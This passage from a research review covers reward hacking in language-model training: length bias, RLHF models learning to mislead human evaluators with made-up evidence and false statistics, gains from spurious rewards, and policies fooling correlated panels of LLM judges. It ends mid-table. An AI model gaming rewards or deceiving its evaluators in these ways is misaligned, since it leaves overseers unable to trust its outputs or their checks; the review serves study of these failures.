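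Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to write stories, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold model and smaller judges as proxies. In one run the gold Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The proxies in that series of runs reasoned before giving a verdict, and the timing of the peak depended strongly on policy size. The policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked at around step 460, near the end of the recorded training, while the 4-billion policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion policy at about step 130. Gao and colleagues had found almost no effect of policy size, but they measured KL divergence instead of training steps, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

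Proxies that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but in seven of eight comparisons the gold model gave higher ratings to policies trained with proxies that answered immediately. The gold model also answered immediately and came from the same family as the proxies, so it may have shared their preferences. Raychev and colleagues had another, much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of these settings. It chose the story from the policy with the higher gold rating 42 times, too close to half to settle the question. In one of the settings, 94% of the stories from the policy with the higher gold rating began with the same line.

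## Common causes that lift many scores at once, 2023 to 2026

In the gold-reward experiments, researchers could see true quality fall because they had a stand-in for it. Most developers have only the reward and some secondary metrics. Lambert and Calandra warned in 2023 that developers assume evaluation results will follow the reward model's score for whatever policy they are training, which "is not proven". Developers also use extra compute to search for stable training runs in which the reward keeps rising, and this selection makes a mismatch between reward and evaluation results more likely.

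When several metrics rise together, the cause may be something they share, such as sensitivity to answer length. A developer who suspects length can compare old and new answers of equal length. If the gain disappears, length explains it. But this comparison works only for features that someone has thought to measure, and some that researchers have found since 2023 are much harder to measure than length.

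### Length and style

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on 7-billion-parameter language models in three settings: general questions with human preferences (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes as preferences (Stack), and conversations with synthetic preferences (RLCD). Both reward and answer length rose in all three. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

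The team sorted the answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. These increases accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from the shift to longer answers. The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the WebGPT figure was 15%.

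The team then discarded the reward model and trained on length alone, with the highest reward at a chosen target length. Language models prompted to act as human annotators compared the results with the starting model's answers:

| Win rate against the starting model | Ordinary RLHF | Reward for length only | Longest of 8 answers from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
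| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

In the last column, picking the longest of eight answers on WebGPT and RLCD produced longer text than training on length did, but the annotators hardly liked it better than the starting model's usual answers, or liked it less, so they were evidently not judging by length alone. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a policy rewarded for length under a KL penalty learns to write more descriptively, since padding an answer with repetition would take it too far from its starting point. Some of the improvement may therefore have been real, but training on the learned reward model achieved almost nothing that training on length alone did not.

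The WebGPT reward model's accuracy on preference data was a poor indicator of how much it relied on length. The model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time. When the team balanced the training data so that length no longer helped to predict the winner, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

These results are now history, and correcting for length has become routine. The problem has not gone away, though. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list length, markdown formatting and emojis among the features that policies still exploit. Their own method updates the reward model during training, using the policy's internal states. It raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, by 5.2 to 8.0%, and the length-controlled win rate by 2.9 to 6.1%. Most of the gain seems to have survived the correction. (A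 correction can also remove too much, because some longer answers are longer because they contain more useful information.)

### Approval without correctness

Persuasiveness is harder to correct for than length, because it affects the people who would have to notice it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied it using two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

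For the questions, the team trained one policy with a reward model built from human judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

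They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know which version of the model had produced each output.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
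| Change in human approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, people choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The last row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't be explained by the two versions failing different problems.

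The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical, and it might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF the model argued consistently and supplied convincing false statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own small tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator tried, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

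The reward is a more likely explanation than carelessness by the students. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less. The students also spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, which makes carelessness unlikely.

The usual way of validating a proxy, checking how well it agrees with human verdicts, would have favored the wrong reward here, the two simple tests. Passing those tests correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), while passing the full set of tests correlated at only 0.49.

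The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the numbers probably don't apply to current models or to experts with more time. But developers who spot-check a new version usually have little time too. The team's probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, didn't help either. Probes of this kind detect deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but this one did little better than guessing on these models.

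### Random rewards and better mathematics scores

Automatic checking should stop models from earning reward for persuasive wrong answers, because the program compares only the final answer with a known solution. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on such checks. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reward matters by replacing it with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before this training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

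| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

Scores on AMC and AIME 2024, two other sets of competition problems, also rose. A team that had accidentally trained on random rewards could have seen three benchmarks improve and concluded that its method worked. The same spurious rewards almost never helped Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

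Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training on any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, while the same opening lowered a Llama model's score by 21.6 points.

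The habit can't be the whole explanation. When the team also required answers to contain no Python, the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared, but rewarding wrong answers still raised scores on MATH-500. Unlike the models trained with other rewards, the model trained on correct answers used more code at first and then less as its accuracy in ordinary language improved, so it was probably learning something the others did not.

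Random rewards can strengthen a model's common habits because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, limits its updates. GRPO draws a group of answers to each problem, then makes the tokens in answers with above-average reward more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. However, GRPO limits, or clips, how far one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.7 can rise to 0.84, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Unusual choices therefore hit the limit sooner, so training favors common ones. In runs without clipping, scores rose or fell by chance.

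Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal. In their view, it makes the policy more predictable, which helps only under some conditions. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models. They cite a critique by Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers a possible reconciliation. It reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task, and that the model almost never wrote code on either. Different models may have different habits, which are useful on different tasks.

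Memory is another candidate. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each benchmark problem and asked it to continue. For more than half of MATH-500 it reproduced the rest of the problem word for word, which suggests that the problems were in its training data. A Llama model managed this for 3.8%. Their figures line up well with the gains that Shao and colleagues reported:

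| Benchmark | Problems completed word for word | Gain from random or wrong-answer rewards, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.4 to 24.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | Between −0.4 and 4.5 |

The two AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so three rows are weak evidence of a trend. Still, the model had probably seen the benchmarks that improved together, and its score hardly changed on the one written after its training data ended. The model also completed 42% of the AMC problems. Agreement between MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent benchmarks would be.

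Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no lasting improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. This is good evidence that contamination matters, but it doesn't rule out the habit explanation, because a habit that helps with competition problems may be useless for long sums. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates memory shortcuts in particular layers of the Qwen models. But its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion.

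The cause is still unsettled, but under all of these explanations the random reward carried no information about mathematics. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test new methods on several model families and also train on a spurious reward for comparison, as a drug trial uses a placebo.

### Answers in the right place

A model's score can also rise without any change in its answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than its developers or standardized evaluations had. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. The suspected causes were usually prompts, sampling settings and software that failed to find the answer in the model's output.

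In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of a gain can come from the last of these. Scoring programs often look for the final answer inside a box, a piece of mathematical markup. On one physics question, a model ended its response with a plain sentence giving the correct option, B. After RLVR training, it put the same B in a box. A program that reads only boxed answers would mark the first response wrong and the second right.

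Lyu compared four pairs of released 7-billion-parameter models, each pair a starting model and a version of it trained on mathematics. He scored their answers to three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics with scoring programs from public code, and again with a program that finds the answer wherever the model states it. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs but 4.0 points with the more flexible one on the same answers, so 82% of the gain came from how the answers were formatted. When language models read the answers independently, the estimated share was 77%.

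The share was above 80% on each of the three benchmarks. The main thing the three gains had in common was the scoring program, but a researcher might easily have taken them as separate confirmations that training on mathematics improves general knowledge and reasoning. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models with a different training recipe, however, almost none of the gain came from format, because the starting model already used the box when asked. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some of the programs to benchmarks for which their makers don't use them, so the 82% is not a correction to any published results.

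### Gains that survive

These results don't show that RLVR only changes habits and formatting. Correct rewards kept working on problems that no model could have memorized, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a real gain can come from changing a small share of tokens. The researchers had a small Qwen3 model without reinforcement learning write solutions to 120 AIME problems. Wherever its preferred next token differed from the trained version's, they substituted the trained version's choice. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy.

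The untrained model could therefore do most of the reasoning itself, but it needed help with a few decisions. Even making it start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. A change that looks purely stylistic can evidently lead a model to reason better, so a developer shouldn't dismiss a gain just because the wording also changed.

Several metrics can also improve together for good reasons. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tracks accuracy alongside two measures of the quality of a model's written reasoning. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, RLVR raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, while one measure rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and the other from 0.23 to 0.42. The reasoning measures fell during training on some other tasks, so their rise on the hard MATH problems is some evidence of real improvement.

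### Several reward models at once

Developers sometimes combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, hoping each will cover what the others miss. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied how such a combination fails. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reply a person had written. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The target was an average of several other text metrics.

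When the team optimized either reward alone, the target rose and then fell. They call the value at which a reward stops being useful its *proxy point*. Because the rewards were correlated, training on one also moved the other, so the best combination of values differed from the two separate proxy points.

As a simplified example, suppose quality is s − s²/4, where s is the sum of two rewards. If a developer raises one reward while the other stays at zero, quality peaks when the first reaches 2, so 2 looks like a safe stopping point. If both rewards rise together, quality peaks when each reaches 1. By the time both reach 2, quality has fallen back to zero, where it started, although the combined reward is twice what it was at the peak.

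Moskovitz and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights during training, giving each reward more weight while it was below its proxy point and less once it reached that point. This improved the results, but finding the proxy points required measuring the target, either across several training runs or repeatedly during one. The target was also only an average of text metrics, so the experiment is better evidence that correlation moves the stopping point than that the method would satisfy users.

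### Correlation that breaks under optimization

Length, persuasive arguments and boxed answers can all be good signs of quality until a policy learns to produce them regardless of quality. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern, starting from a *reference policy*, such as the assistant before RLHF. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the target across the reference policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy does worse on the target than the reference policy.

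The first condition excludes rewards nobody would expect to work, such as the negative of the target. The second sets a threshold, so a policy that improves less than hoped doesn't automatically count as hacking. An earlier definition counted a proxy as safe only if it was essentially a rescaled copy of the target, which is too strict to be practical. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation-based definition allows the target to be arbitrarily low for actions the reference policy never takes.

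Laidlaw and colleagues' bound subtracts from the proxy's gain a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and at a correlation of 0.9 this penalty is about half as large as at 0.5. They measure the movement with chi-squared divergence (χ²) instead of the usual KL divergence. Both depend on how much more likely each response is under the new policy than under the old one. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's responses, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. The difference matters most for responses that used to be very rare:

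| Change in the policy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers go from 50% of responses to 70% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| A bizarre kind of answer goes from one in a million to one in a hundred | 0.08 | 100 |

The two changes are equally large when measured by KL divergence, but the old data contain many long answers from which to judge their value and almost no bizarre ones. A χ² penalty leaves the policy fairly free to produce more long answers while strongly discouraging bizarre ones.

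In their RLHF experiment, the χ² penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, only slightly above the 16.81 with KL, though results with χ² also varied less between runs. The benefit was much larger in a simulation of insulin treatment when they penalized changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its individual actions. Giving slightly too little insulin each time is only a small change in each action, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot giving single responses, the two kinds of penalty are the same. In all these comparisons, the team used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which developers normally can't do.

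The definition of reward hacking is about harm, so it leaves out some of the misleading gains in this section. For example, Wen and colleagues found that approval rose while correctness stayed roughly the same. This would not count as reward hacking, even though the evaluators had become much easier to fool.

The bound applies to any metric that correlates with the target, including an average of several. Suppose each metric equals the target plus an error with the same variance as the target, so that its correlation with the target is 0.71. Averaging four metrics with unrelated errors raises the correlation to 0.89, while averaging four copies of one metric leaves it at 0.71. If χ² is 4, the average must rise by more than 0.89 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement in the target when the errors are unrelated, and by more than 1.41 when the metrics are copies.

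## How many independent opinions a panel of judges holds, 2023 to 2026

If one reward model overrates long answers and another overrates confident ones, only the first will overrate an answer that is merely long. Using several judges is meant to limit such errors, but this depends on the judges making different mistakes. Researchers who measured how much the mistakes differ found that recent panels of nine or ten language models were equivalent to about two to four independent judges.

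### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-reward experiment with five proxy reward models instead of one. The five started from the same pretrained language model, learned from the same comparisons, and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, which set the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training examples. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters. To imitate disagreement among human raters, the team also ran a version with wrong labels on 25% of the comparisons.

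"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tests three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance. The last two are conservative rules, because an answer can't do well under them if even one reward model scores it very low. With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score never started to fall under the conservative rules, but it did under the plain average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a fall. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold score.

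Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic, partly because they also examined what the optimized policies wrote. They pretrained the language model T5 five times, each time from different random parameters and on a different sample of the same web text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 had nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest ones for summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

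When a reward model picked the best of many answers, reward models from the same pretraining run rated its pick much higher than reward models from different runs did. Fine-tuning a pretrained model again with a new seed evidently leaves many of its errors in place. Ensembles drawn from five pretraining runs therefore worked better. Their chosen summaries of Reddit posts beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models.

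Those win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When the team evaluated the policies with PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on those data, they saw more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs. The larger reward model probably shared some of the errors that the policies were exploiting.

Some exploits fooled every member of even the more diverse ensembles:

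| Task | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| Helpful conversation | Write about half of its answers as lists |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Write summaries twice as long, and copy more from the post |
| Factually accurate news summaries | Write short summaries with fewer numbers in them |

Only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the conversation data were lists, so the raters had shown no preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues think that reward models disagree usefully about answers close to their training examples, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when a policy moves far from those examples. A conservative rule for combining the scores can't discount an answer that all five models overrate.

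### The effective number of judges

The average correlation between judges' errors determines how much a panel is worth. Suppose there are n judges, the error of each has variance σ², and the errors of any two correlate at ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m fully independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of judges*:

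m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

m equals n when the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.25, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most four independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read pairs of statements and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "a man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "a man is making music", contradicts "the stage is empty", and neither implies nor contradicts "the man is famous". Kohli used 1,000 pairs, each labeled by 100 people, and counted the most common label as correct.

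The judges' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label. Unanimous verdicts were therefore wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

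The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulations, nine independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, a developer needs labeled examples to know which judge is best, and the panel beat the average judge, which was right 67.5% of the time.

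Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the effective number, and having the judges reason before answering lowered it to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

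Newer models do not seem more independent. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. The three were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Wrong reference labels might explain part of that correlation. Suppose each judge prefers the worse answer 5% of the time, independently of the others, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. The judges would then appear about 92% accurate, with errors correlated at 0.33, because every judge that correctly rejects a wrong label is counted as mistaken. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels made little difference to their panel of ten open-weight judges, but those judges were right only 63% of the time, so most of their apparent errors were real.

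A panel with a higher effective number isn't always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83 because the weak judges made different mistakes. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The effective number measures how well a panel's errors cancel out, regardless of how common they are.

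Ignoring the correlation can also make a small difference look statistically significant. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes but far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference when they treated every vote as independent but not when they counted each pair of answers once.

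### Why models from different makers err alike

Developers often choose judges from different companies, hoping their errors will be unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using the answers of several hundred models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models agree on most questions by being right. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options, the figures were 42% and 12.7%.

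When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Models from different companies can also make very similar errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

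Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If both are right 90% of the time, for example, they will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of this.

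Similarity affects how models judge each other. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, and marks down a better model for correctly answering questions that the judge gets wrong. In one case from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges in the study favored models that made similar errors, even after the team corrected for accuracy, and the bias extended beyond models of the same family.

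Nobody has established why the errors are so similar. The models learn from much the same text, and developers then train them further in similar ways. Hossain and colleagues tested one part of that later training, reinforcement learning on preferences, in small models. It slightly reduced the correlation between errors, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this step alone can't explain the high correlation between frontier judges.

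Even a different kind of system may not add an independent opinion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with classifier-like systems that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. On criteria graded on a scale, the two kinds of judge agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Sending the classifiers' uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, because the language models were mostly wrong on the same cases.

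### An error that every judge shares

To calculate the effective number, a developer needs correct answers to compare with the judges' verdicts. Without them, the developer has only the judges' scores, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

Suppose three judges each give an answer 8 out of 10. Its quality may be 8, with no judge mistaken, or it may be 5, with all three overrating it by 3 points because they believe the same false statistic. In general,

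score from judge j = quality + error of judge j

If we add any amount to the quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, the scores stay the same. We therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone, and adding more judges with the same error doesn't help.

Developers often treat disagreement among judges as a warning sign. It does reveal errors that differ between judges, but a shared error raises all the scores together and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Write each judge's error as c + u, where c is the shared part and u is the judge's own. If these parts are independent and there are J judges,

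variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. Two hypothetical panels of four judges show how far these can diverge:

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Panel B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

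Panel B's judges disagree a tenth as much, but the variance of their average error is twice as large. The conservative rules that Coste and colleagues tested have the same weakness. If five reward models all overrate an answer by the same amount, the lowest score is just as inflated as the average, and there is no variance to penalize.

Selecting from more candidates exploits the shared error. Suppose one answer in 20 contains a false statistic that adds 3 points to every judge's score. A single answer has a 5% chance of containing it, but among 50 answers the chance that at least one does is 92%, and the panel is then likely to pick such an answer. Afrin and Shihab prove a general limit for errors whose extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution. When a panel picks the best of K candidates, it overrates its choice on average by at most

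√(2 × v × log K)

where v is the variance of the panel's average error. This leaves out any error that applies equally to every answer to the prompt, since such an error doesn't affect which answer wins.

If nine judges make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, v is 1/9 and the limit for 100 candidates is about 1.0 point. If their errors correlate at 0.391, as in Kohli's panel, the limit is about 2.1 points. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would lower it only to 1.9 points.

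To detect an error that judges share, a developer needs an outside measurement of quality, such as an expert's rating. If the expert gives an answer a 5 and three judges all score it higher, the judges may well have overrated it, but the expert could also be too strict. Over many answers, one expert's random errors look like an error the judges share, because subtracting the expert's rating from each judge's score adds the same mistake to every result. If the true shared error has a variance of 1 and the expert's errors have a variance of 0.5, the developer will estimate the shared error's variance as 1.5.

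A second anchor solves this problem if its errors are independent of the first anchor's and of the judges'. The developer calculates the judges' apparent errors against each anchor separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. The anchors' own errors cancel on average, which leaves the correct estimate of 1. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge, since two related language models are unlikely to err independently.

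The method worked in their simulations, but the results with real models were mixed. SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and five judges scored them. Only 3% of the answers were correct. On the 120 problems set aside for testing, the answer with the highest average score was correct 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single judges. The panel also overrated its choices less than single judges did. None of the other rules that Afrin and Shihab tried, including choosing by the lowest score, was reliably better than the plain average.

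They also derived a guaranteed limit on how much a panel can overrate its choice in a real task. Estimated from the 80 pairs of answers they had, the limit was valid but too loose to be informative, and a useful one would have required about 100,000 pairs. When they compared two anchors that were themselves learned judges, the rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers depend most on learned anchors because they have no exact answers.

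### Good correlation, poor choices

Because selection compares answers to the same prompt, a judge can correlate well with quality across many prompts and still choose badly. In this made-up example, the judge recognizes which prompts tend to get good answers but always prefers the worse of the two:

| Prompt | Quality of the two answers | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 and 8 | 8 and 9 |
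| Medium | 5 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
| Hard | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |

Across the six answers, the scores correlate with quality at 0.94. Two judges with this habit would also agree with each other almost perfectly.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found a milder version of this in practice. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference ratings overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring answer gave 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

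Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt received equal scores. It could often tell which answer was better when it compared two directly. It achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement that way, against 21.1% when it scored the same pairs separately. Some of the pairs were very easy, which raises both figures.

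### Scoring a training run with held-out judges

Developers can keep some judges out of training and use them only for evaluation. Yang and colleagues did this with one stronger judge, whose scores fell while the training judge's kept rising. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement between the two judges is less reassuring.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with its own verdicts as the reward. The model accepted 94% of its own answers after training, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Held-out judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Even a rule that required approval from all three families passed 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

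Choosing judges with uncorrelated errors would have done little to prevent this. After training, all three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers. Independent judges with the same acceptance rates would have unanimously accepted about 497, because training had raised every judge's acceptance rate. An effective number calculated on older answers can't show how far training will raise the judges' acceptance rates together.

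Zhou's experiment made such failures more likely by having the model answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. When the model reasoned first, it was right about 80% of the time, so there were fewer wrong answers that could be accepted as correct. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was about 9 to 13 points with reasoning, compared with 74 without it.

A more capable judge can help more than additional ones. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter policy against fixed judges on the same kind of problems. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the policy's answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. But judges of similar size from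 different families varied widely, so size alone is a poor guide. Policies can also fool judges that reason before deciding. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against such judges learned to write misleading outputs that also scored highly with a separate, stronger judge and on a public benchmark.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing criteria for a good answer. During training, one judge decided which criteria an answer met. This judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 76 to 82% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92%.

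Every 25 steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured what share of them all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
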